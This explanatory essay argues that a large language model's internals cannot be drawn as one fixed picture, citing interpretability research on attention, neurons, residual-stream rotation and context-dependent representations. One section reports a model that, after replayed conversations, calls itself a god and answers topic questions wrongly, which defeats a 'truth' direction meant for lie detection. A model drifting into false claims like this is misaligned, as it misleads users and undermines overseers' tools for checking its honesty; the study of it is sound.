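# Why a large AI model's internals cannot be shown as one fixed picture

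## What a fixed picture of a network would have to show

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers learned in training that then stay the same for every input. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model uses these weights to produce its output. One hope in the field has been to draw a fixed picture, meaning a single, complete diagram that names the model's parts, explains what they mean, shows how they connect, and holds for any input.

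In one sense, a model's weight file is already a fixed picture of it. The file is complete and unchanging, and anyone who has it can run the model and reproduce its behaviour. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, stresses that researchers have full access to everything inside a model and lack only a way to read it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) likewise says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each unit does simple arithmetic, but do not understand why the arithmetic produces the behaviour. The open question is whether a fixed picture can be both readable to people and faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes.

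### One prompt, one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To see what a picture of one would have to contain, take the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like". The grammatical next word is "does", which agrees with the singular "athlete", but the plural "managers" is nearer the verb and acts as a distraction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used sentences like this to study Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

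The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a list that every later layer reads from and adds to. The stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). These numbers are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input, while its weights stay the same.

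A layer then does two things. Its attention heads carry information between tokens. At the position of "like", a head computes a share for every token so far, with the shares adding up to one, and collects a mixture of what those tokens' streams contain:

$$\text{output at } i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream of token $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weights, so they are fixed, while the shares $A_{ij}$ are activations. A head that gave most of its attention to "athlete" could carry the information that the subject is singular to the end of the sentence, where the model needs it.

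After the heads comes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has numbers. In the simplest design a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function (one that, for instance, turns every negative value into zero), and adds a multiple of its own fixed list back to the stream. If $a$ is what the heads added and $m$ what the neurons added, the stream after layer $i$ is

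$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, does this 96 times. A final matrix then turns the stream at "like" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "does" scores higher than "do", the model has the grammar right.

### Directions, features and circuits

None of this shows where the model represents "singular". It might be in one neuron or along a direction, which is a fixed combination of coordinates. Suppose the stream had only two numbers and the model used 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A stream of (3, 1) would then score 2.6 along that direction, and a reader who looked at either number alone could miss what the combination tracks. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, that the model represents and uses. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and this matters because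 features are supposed to be the named boxes in the diagram.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce a given behaviour, but the definition of those parts and connections has shifted. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined the connections as the weights between features, so they change only if the weights do. Arora and colleagues allow both the parts and the connections to depend on the input, and they count the same neuron at two different tokens as two parts.

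To test a circuit, researchers use ablation: they switch off or replace some part of the model and watch what changes. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, interviewed for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compared the work to finding out how a mouse works. In the version that Arora and colleagues used, every neuron outside the circuit gets its average value over a set of texts, so that it no longer carries anything about the sentence at hand. Let $m$ be the margin by which the right verb form beats the wrong one. Then

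$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

with each $m$ averaged over many sentences. If the whole model's margin were 4, the circuit's 3.6 and the fully ablated model's 0, the circuit would score 0.9. In Llama, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect 1 on the agreement sentences. That is an impressive reduction. It is also a result about four sentence templates, and since the formula averages before it divides, a good score is compatible with mistakes on individual sentences.

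### Where the hope of a complete map came from

The vocabulary of features and circuits comes from work on image recognition. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs and has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

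Olah and colleagues' best evidence came from neurons that respond to curves. Artificial images made to activate such a neuron showed curves, and when the team rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. Most convincingly, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. In a later layer, they found a car detector that responded to windows above and wheels below. They acknowledged that true statements about a whole network are very hard to make, and that they had avoided the difficulty by studying tiny pieces. They hoped that, with enough effort, statements about the whole would break down into statements about pieces.

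Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into source code. They managed this for toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP neurons. The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where that work appeared, nevertheless states the aim without restriction, as turning transformer language models into computer programs that humans can understand. A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, defined the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

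By 2025 researchers disagreed about that goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and bet that a reliable diagnostic tool of that sort would exist within five to ten years. At the end of the year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team wrote that near-complete understanding still looked far out of reach but could not be ruled out. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, attributed the change partly to a case in which a simple intervention on a model's activations had worked better than complex methods.

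In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI replied by defending the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao pointed to circuits far simpler than those of 2022, found in small models that Gao's team had trained to be easy to read. But Gao conceded that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

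The optimists gained support in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that networks look opaque mostly because of bad tools. Nanda objected, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), that understanding some of what a neuron does falls far short of guaranteeing that nothing has been left out.

### Five requirements

Without a definition of full understanding, it helps to start with something people fully understand, such as a simple thermostat. It has a sensor, a dial, a comparator, a relay and a heater. Its wiring diagram shows the same five parts and the same connections on cold and warm days, and the sensor's voltage always represents the room's temperature. Anyone who suspects that a different diagram is correct can open the case and check. The diagram fits on a card, and a reader can use it to predict correctly when the heater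 will come on. The same goes for a three-line program that does the thermostat's job.

A fixed picture of a language model would need the same five properties:

1. Fixed parts. One list of units has to serve for every input. The list fails if a unit that looks single on some prompts has to become two on others.
2. Fixed meanings. Each unit has to stand for the same thing wherever it is active. A neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and also to the fronts of cars breaks this rule, at least on the face of it.
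3. Fixed connections. A line between two units has to mark an influence that is there for every input. It fails if the end of a sentence draws on the second word in one prompt and on the fifth in another.
4. No equally good rival. If two diagrams with different parts pass every test equally well, neither can claim to be the picture of the model.
5. Readable size with small error. The weight file has no error and is unreadable. "It predicts the next word" is readable, and useless for telling whether the model will choose "does" or "do".

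The last requirement involves a trade-off because leaving parts out makes a diagram shorter but usually less accurate. Nobody has settled how much error is tolerable. After a year of work with learned lists of features, the DeepMind team admitted that they did not know how to tell from a list's error what the list was good for. Size is an equally difficult problem. Amodei reported more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that full human understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind.

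### No picture, or no single correct one

The claim that a model's internals cannot be shown as one fixed picture can mean two different things. One is that no diagram of a readable size has fixed parts, meanings and connections. The other is that several such diagrams exist and nothing singles out one of them as correct. People easily confuse the two, but evidence for the second can count against the first, because producing two of them shows that such diagrams exist.

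Having several descriptions is often harmless. Textbooks present an attention layer as a machine that stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and got a sum of separate contributions:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_1 + W_O^{2} r_2$$

The two sides are equal for every input. One shows a single machine and the other shows independent heads, but a line of algebra converts one into the other, so they don't conflict. Competing diagrams are a problem when no such conversion exists and they give conflicting answers to a practical question, such as what the model will do after someone removes a certain part.

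The two claims also need different kinds of support. Two diagrams that do equally well are enough to refute uniqueness. Proving impossibility takes an argument that covers every diagram anyone could draw, in any vocabulary, and the failure to find a working diagram since 2020 is only weak evidence for it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite presumption, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. If they are right, a diagram would have something to be faithful to, though the explanation might not fit on a page.

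A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay suggested that every small region of possible inputs might have its own good explanation while no single explanation covers them all, much as an atlas covers the globe with flat maps that do not join into one flat sheet. In that case, no fixed picture could show the whole network, but people could still draw many local ones. According to another comment on the essay, to be certain of even one local explanation, a person would have to establish that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it.

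### Which obstacle bears on which requirement

Attention heads compute where to take information from separately for each input, which counts against fixed connections. The residual stream's coordinates are poor candidates for fixed parts, because rotating its axes, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, makes it harder to keep the picture to a readable size, because the list of parts can grow far longer than the list of coordinates. Polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so they do not have fixed meanings. When several components do the same job, or one takes over when another fails, ablation is a poor guide to which fixed connections to draw. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn to rewrite activations as short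 sums from a long list of directions, can yield different lists for the same model, so no list is the only candidate. Similarly, two circuits or two algorithms can account equally well for one behaviour.

Some of these obstacles are more certain than others. The freedom to rotate the residual stream follows from the algebra of the architecture, so no experiment will remove it. How many neurons have several unrelated meanings is an empirical question, and Cammarata's essay gives reason to doubt the usual answer.

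## How the computation changes with the input

A transformer's weights stay fixed after training, but its effective network (the influences between units on a particular prompt) changes from one prompt to the next. This happens because transformers multiply activations by other activations as well as by weights. They do this in attention, in the neurons, in normalisation and, in many recent models, when they select which weights to use. If a network only multiplied activations by weights and added up the results, one unit would always influence another by the same amount, and a diagram could show that amount as a line of fixed thickness.

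### Four places where the input sets the connections

Attention shares come from scores. At token $i$ a head turns the stream into a short list of numbers, the query, and it turns the stream of every token $j$ so far into another short list, the key. The better the two lists match, the higher the score $s_{ij}$ and the larger the share $A_{ij}$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

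where $d_k$ is the length of the lists. Take "The athlete that the managers like" again, and pretend that a head at "like" has only the two nouns to read from. If "athlete" scores 2 and "managers" scores 0, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the shares are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. In another sentence the scores could be 0 and 2, and the shares would swap. The head's matrices are the same in both cases, yet it carries mostly information about the earlier noun in one and about the later noun in the other.

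Neurons change the effective network by switching on and off. Two neurons of the simplest kind, which set negative values to zero (a function called ReLU), are enough to show the effect:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Below 0 both neurons are off and the output is 0 whatever $x$ is. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on, and the output equals $x$. Above 1 both are on, and $x - (x - 1)$ is always 1. The slope is therefore 0, then 1, then 0 again, so whether $x$ influences the output depends on $x$. Each neuron is on or off, so $n$ neurons allow at most $2^n$ patterns, which for 300 neurons is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (The bound can be very loose. Here only three of the four patterns occur, because the second neuron is never on without the first.)

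Most recent open models use gated neurons, which don't switch sharply on or off. In Llama 3, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the stream. It multiplies one sum, $u$, by $\text{sigmoid}(u)$, which is always between 0 and 1, and then multiplies the result by the other sum. Suppose the other sum is 1 on two prompts. If $u$ is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, the neuron's output is about 2.86 on the first and −0.14 on the second.

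Normalisation also depends on the input, though this is easier to overlook. Before the heads and neurons read the stream, the model divides it by its size, usually the root mean square of its entries. A stream of (3, 1) has size $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so its first entry becomes 1.34. A stream of (3, 9) has size 6.71, so the same 3 becomes 0.45. A neuron that reads only the first entry therefore receives a third of the signal in the second case, because another component wrote a larger number to the second entry.

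In a mixture-of-experts model, the input also determines which weights are used. Some layers contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. This doesn't have to make the model harder to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and Lee (2026) found that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and argued that these models are inherently interpretable at the level of experts. An expert that runs rarely but always does the same job would meet the requirement of fixed meaning quite well. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrank each expert to a single neuron and removed its nonlinear function, so that selecting neurons replaces the switching and gating used in other designs. Schug reports gains in both efficiency and interpretability.

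### A different network for every prompt

James Golden showed how completely three of these mechanisms account for the changes. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, ran a model on one prompt and then treated the attention shares, the gates and the normalisation factors as constants, at the values they had on that prompt. What remains is linear. Each input token's starting list $x_i$ goes through a single matrix $J_i$, and the sum is the model's final output list:

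$$y = \sum_i J_i(x)\, x_i$$

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of around one in a million. Infinitely many matrices turn one given list of numbers into another, so matching a single output is easy. The result is informative because Golden's matrices come from the model's own arithmetic, with only those three things held fixed. But the matrices lose their accuracy even for nearby inputs, so each new prompt needs new ones.

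Another line of work starts by deleting the prompt and asks what change to the weights would make up for it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that for a simple transformer block a small change to the MLP's weights is enough. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to many layers and to the gated, normalised and mixture-of-experts designs in current use. Let $z$ be what the MLP receives without the earlier text and $z_C$ what it receives with it. The change to a weight matrix $W$ is

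$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

For example, a neuron with weights (2, 3) might receive the input $z$ = (1, 0) without the context and $z_C$ = (1, 1) with it. Its weighted sum is then 2 without the context and 5 with it. The formula adds (3, 0) to the weights, and the patched neuron, with weights (5, 3), has a weighted sum of 5 even without the context. A further patch replaces what attention added directly to the stream.

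Goldwaser and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 1B with a request for a Mars weather forecast delivered by a slightly annoyed robot. Without the request, the patched model produced the same tokens that the original model produced with it, but they had to compute a new patch for every token. Read literally, the theorem means that a prompt gives the model different weights at each step. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model works by patching itself, and that infinitely many other patches would produce the same outputs.

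### One unit, several apparent meanings

A unit could always mean the same thing even if its connections vary. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that meaning may vary too in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a Google language model from 2018. They collected the ten sentences from each dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron and looked for a shared pattern. For neuron 221, sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Sentences from a Wikipedia dataset described events and opened with a date, while those from novels had characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron with confidence. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

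Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the model's final-layer output, so their result is not direct evidence about the hidden units of an MLP. The coordinates were not special either, since annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. The researchers explain that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore belong to some cluster of similar sentences, and that cluster will differ between datasets.

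The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the method of reading top examples than against the idea of fixed meanings. The same experiments found some stable meanings. For 1.9% of coordinate–word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily in all four datasets as sentences activated the coordinate more strongly, whereas chance would produce close to none.

The problem persists in work on models newer than BERT. Researchers now often have one language model describe a feature from examples and another test how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this for features from sparse autoencoders, using four collections of text (two from the general web, one from Wikipedia and one of computer code). They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent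 differences between features, with 1 being perfect. Reliability across the four collections ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. With one scoring method, the ten best-scoring features on one web collection overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict.

Much of the instability is measurement noise rather than features changing meaning between texts, because reliability was about as bad, from −0.08 to 0.35, when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection. Some of it may be real specialisation, since a feature for programming syntax ought to score badly on novels. *Circuit Insights* (2025) identifies another problem: when a feature responds to several things, the description usually captures whichever one dominates the top examples.

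In November 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this old worry as an objection to Goodfire's claim that neurons are mostly readable. It argued that the choice of texts is extremely important because interpretability research set out to anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the neurons on gibberish, on system prompts, on attempts to get around a model's safety training and on random patterns that a model has to pick up from the prompt itself. It reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to run these tests but no evidence of how they would turn out. Still, after BERT the demand seems fair, because a label that works on ordinary web text has been tested only on that kind of text.

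### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The meaning of a direction can also appear to change within a single text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by each possible answer. They then fitted a direction to the residual stream at the answer. It separated the answers well, but when they told the model that it was "opposite day", false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

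Perhaps the direction had only tracked which answer the situation called for. So Lampinen and colleagues fitted it again with opposite-day examples included, which forced it to separate true from false in both settings. Then they replayed two conversations that other systems had produced. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other the model discusses chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved direction still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it reversed. The model's answers changed as well:

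| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the direction shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, clearly presented as fiction, changed it far less. Lampinen and colleagues separately tested pushing the model's activations along a related direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. The push worked as usual after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely.

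This is a problem for anyone hoping to build a lie detector from such a direction. It is less clear whether it refutes fixed meanings. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role, and a direction that stood for "what the current speaker would affirm" could keep that meaning throughout a conversation. If so, the label "true" was always wrong, and a more accurate label would apply throughout. The evidence is also limited to a few conversations, and the main experiments don't establish that the model uses the direction to produce its answers.

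Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and Rager (2025) argue that these tools assume that a text's concepts are independent from one moment to the next, while a model's representations change systematically as context builds up. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the earlier text and a part that is new.

### A grid learned from the prompt

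A toy task shows how a representation can change with context. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long sequence of words from a walk over the grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had never seen this arrangement. After enough steps, its average activations for the words formed the grid when projected onto two dimensions. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the activations for "apple" and "orange" started out close together and ended up on opposite sides in the deeper layers.

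When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a scrambled ring, the model still represented their usual order. The ordinary weekly circle stayed in the two dimensions with the most variation, and the scrambled one appeared in the next two.

Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its concepts to fit the prompt and that this reorganisation lets it do the task. *ICLR* thus looked like strong evidence against fixed meanings. A 2026 post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a much simpler explanation. Induction is a copying rule in which the model predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had described it in attention heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. An induction head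 can then find the position after the previous A and read the token there. On the grid, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying always gives a legal step.

The post supports this with ablations. The intact model put about 90% of its probability on legal next words. This fell to about 60% with the 4 strongest induction heads switched off, and to about 40% with 32 off. Switching off 32 previous-token heads lowered it to about 30%, while switching off 32 randomly chosen heads left it at about 85%. The grid shape remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads. That suggests the shape is a side effect of each word's activation picking up a little of the word before it, which would draw neighbours on the grid together. The post reproduced the grid from 16 lists of random numbers in one step, by adding to each list the average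 of its neighbours' lists.

Real heads do something more complicated than this averaging, and the post doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to emerge. But independent evidence supports the view that the model makes little use of the grid's shape. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a walk over a grid and then examples of a rule such as "move two steps down". On a four-by-four grid, the best accuracy was around 40%, even though the models' activations reflected the grid. When the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%.

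### A fixed listing can have many runs

The induction rule suggests the best objection to the argument so far, which is that one fixed description can cover behavior that changes with the input. A sorting program makes different swaps for different lists, but its code stays the same. The two-neuron function has three regimes, but one sentence covers them all: return $x$, but never less than 0 or more than 1. Likewise, an induction head reads from the second word in one prompt and from the fifth in another, but the rule "read from the position after the last occurrence of the current word" describes both cases.

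This objection refutes any argument that a fixed picture is impossible just because the model's activity changes. It also shows that requiring fixed connections is too strict if that means lines between particular positions in a text. A line can represent a rule for where to connect, much as a program can have an instruction to read the next item without specifying which item that is. Even when researchers find different circuits for different inputs, those circuits may perform the same function.

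The objection does not provide a listing of the rules. The weight file is already a listing, so a useful one has to be far shorter, and the rules for a whole model may not be as compact as induction. Even on the grid, with 32 induction heads removed, the model still put about twice as much probability on legal words as an even spread over the sixteen words would. Other heads may apply the same rule, or the model may have other ways to do the task. Some evidence suggests that different rules operate under different conditions. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 models, a longer context straightens the path of activations from token to token when the task is continuous prediction, as in ordinary prose, but not in every kind of task. A listing would need a branch for this difference, and researchers would have to find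 out what triggers it.

The changes have some order. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about a thousand words into a neutral sentence and into others that stressed, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. Each word's activation moved in its own way, and the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation. But the directions varied less for concrete words than for abstract ones, and the pattern of movements in one model helped predict the pattern in another. These correlations are too modest to provide a rule for predicting where a given word will move, but they count against the idea that context scrambles meanings arbitrarily.

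A harder problem is that prompts can act like programs. Someone can read the complete source code of a Python interpreter and still know almost nothing about what a particular script will do when it runs. A prompt such as "Today is opposite day" acts like a short script, changing how the model answers later questions. A correct static account of Gemma would have to explain how such an instruction changes the answers, but a reader might still have to work through the whole conversation to learn what the model will say at the end.

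Because the computation depends on the input, a record of activity can't provide a fixed picture of the model. An attention pattern, a list of top examples or one of Golden's matrices may describe the inputs it came from very well, but it can't represent other inputs. Diagrams for a single prompt can still be useful. A fixed set of rules, with blanks for the input to fill, also remains possible. How short it could be depends on the units used to write it.

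## Why the coordinate axes are partly arbitrary

The simplest way to list a model's internals would be to label each entry of the residual stream and each neuron. This can only work if the model has a privileged basis, meaning a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out, so that individual axes can carry meaning. Neurons have one because each neuron's number goes through a nonlinear function separately. The architecture gives no entry of the residual stream its own role, and anyone can rotate the stream's axes to get a new weight file that behaves exactly like the old one.

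### Rotating the residual stream

Heads and neurons read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and they write to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. Let $x$ be a token's stream and $R$ a rotation, so that $R^\top$ undoes $R$. Now make three replacements throughout the model:

$$x \to Rx, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}$$

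A component that reads the rotated stream gets what it got before, because $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R x = W_{\text{read}}x$. If it then passes a list $y$ to its writing matrix, the new stream is

$$Rx + R\,W_{\text{write}}\,y = R\,(x + W_{\text{write}}\,y)$$

which is the old stream, rotated. The same argument then covers the next layer, and the one after that. The lists that tokens start with count as writing, and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary counts as reading, so every score comes out the same. All the layers must use the same $R$, since they all add to one stream.

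The stream is normalised before each component reads it, so a rotation must be compatible with that step to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Dividing by the root mean square is compatible, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. But many models also learn a separate scale for each coordinate, and these scales have to be merged into the reading matrices before the rotation. LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the average of the entries, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. For the symmetry to be exact, that subtraction has to be merged into the writing matrices.

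Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested this symmetry on a small, randomly initialised transformer in *ARO*, a paper on a training method that exploits it. They measured the largest change in the predicted next-token probabilities. One rotation shared by all the matrices caused essentially no change, or a very small one with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own rotation changed the predictions noticeably. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, had already rotated a trained model with 200 million parameters. Its test loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points.

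If the stream is $h = (1, 0)$ and the model reads it along the direction $w = (1, 0)$, the readout is $w \cdot h = 1$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $h = w \approx (0.71, 0.71)$, and the readout is $0.5 + 0.5$, which is still 1. Someone labeling the axes would see one active axis and one at zero before the rotation, and two equally active axes after it, even though the model computes the same thing.

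The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a rotation of it has about 8.4 million independent angles, and each rotation gives an equivalent weight file. The algebra gives no reason to expect the axes of the file Meta released to mean more than those of any other. Consistent with this, annotators found patterns in BERT's output coordinates no more often than in random directions.

### Why neurons resist rotation

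The trick works only if everything between writing and reading is linear, apart from a rescaling of the whole list. Neurons are not linear. For example, if two ReLU neurons have weighted sums of (1, −1), ReLU sets the negative value to zero and returns (1, 0). If we apply the same 45-degree turn first, the sums become (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, so turning back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

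The choice of axes is much less free for neurons. Reordering them does not change the model's output, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. ReLU neurons can also be rescaled. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so a neuron with twice the incoming weights and half the outgoing weights has the same effect on the stream. In Llama 3, each gated neuron multiplies the gate's output by a separate weighted sum. The weights in that sum can be rescaled this way, but the weights inside the gate cannot, because doubling the gate's input does not double its output.

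A network can also contain redundant neurons, such as two half-strength copies of one neuron or a neuron with outgoing weights of zero. So the list of neurons is not strictly unique, but none of these changes blends two different neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a stronger result in *Contravariance Theory*. If a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's weighted sums into another's, both at one layer and at the next, then the ReLU neurons that matter must match one to one, up to order and scale. Each of these neurons puts a kink in the next layer's sums at the inputs where its own sum crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove a kink, so the other network needs a neuron with its kink in the same place.

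The guarantee covers only neurons that the task requires. If a layer has 400 neurons and no network of that design can do the task using fewer than 300 of them, at least three quarters must match. Yamins and Nayebi also proved versions for approximate agreement and for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. Nobody can say how many neurons predicting text requires, so the theorem can't be used to calculate what share must match in a model like Llama. It does explain why neurons in separately trained networks could end up alike, but the argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no kinks to line up.

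### What is fixed inside an attention head

Attention heads have more freedom than neurons. A head's score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j$$

We can therefore replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ for any invertible matrix $M$ without changing the scores, as long as we also multiply $W_K$ on the left by the inverse of $M$'s transpose. In one dimension, for example, a query of 2 and a key of 3 give the same score as a query of 4 and a key of 1.5. We can also change $W_V$ and $W_O$, the two matrices that carry information between tokens, without changing the head's output. A head adds $W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream, weighted by token $j$'s share of the attention, and replacing $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves this product the same.

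Many current models, including Llama, restrict the first freedom. They mark word order by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. $M$ can then only rotate and rescale within each pair. The freedom in the value and output matrices is unaffected.

A label such as "the fifth query coordinate tracks plurals" is therefore no more reliable than a label for a coordinate of the stream. A diagram can avoid such labels by showing the two products instead. One determines where the head attends and the other what it copies, and neither depends on the choice of $M$.

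### How training breaks the symmetry

Training can favour some axes even when the architecture does not, and by 2023 there was clear evidence that it does. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should usually spread over many coordinates, so something had to be favouring particular axes.

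Elhage and colleagues found the same thing in their 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features point in random directions, the entries should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3, while a few extreme entries make kurtosis higher. It was far above 3 on the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

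The researchers then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Numerical rounding did not appear to be the cause either, since the rotated model worked as well as the original. In the most informative experiment, they trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, so that the layers computed in one set of coordinates and communicated in another. The model learned equally well, but its outliers now appeared only in the coordinates the layers used, not in those of the stream.

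Elhage and colleagues tentatively identified Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely remaining explanation for why the coordinate axes are not fully arbitrary. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that measure how the error responds to each weight. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so its first step changes all weights by about the same amount. For a gradient of (3, 1), that step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) when rotated back. Adam's direction therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in either case.

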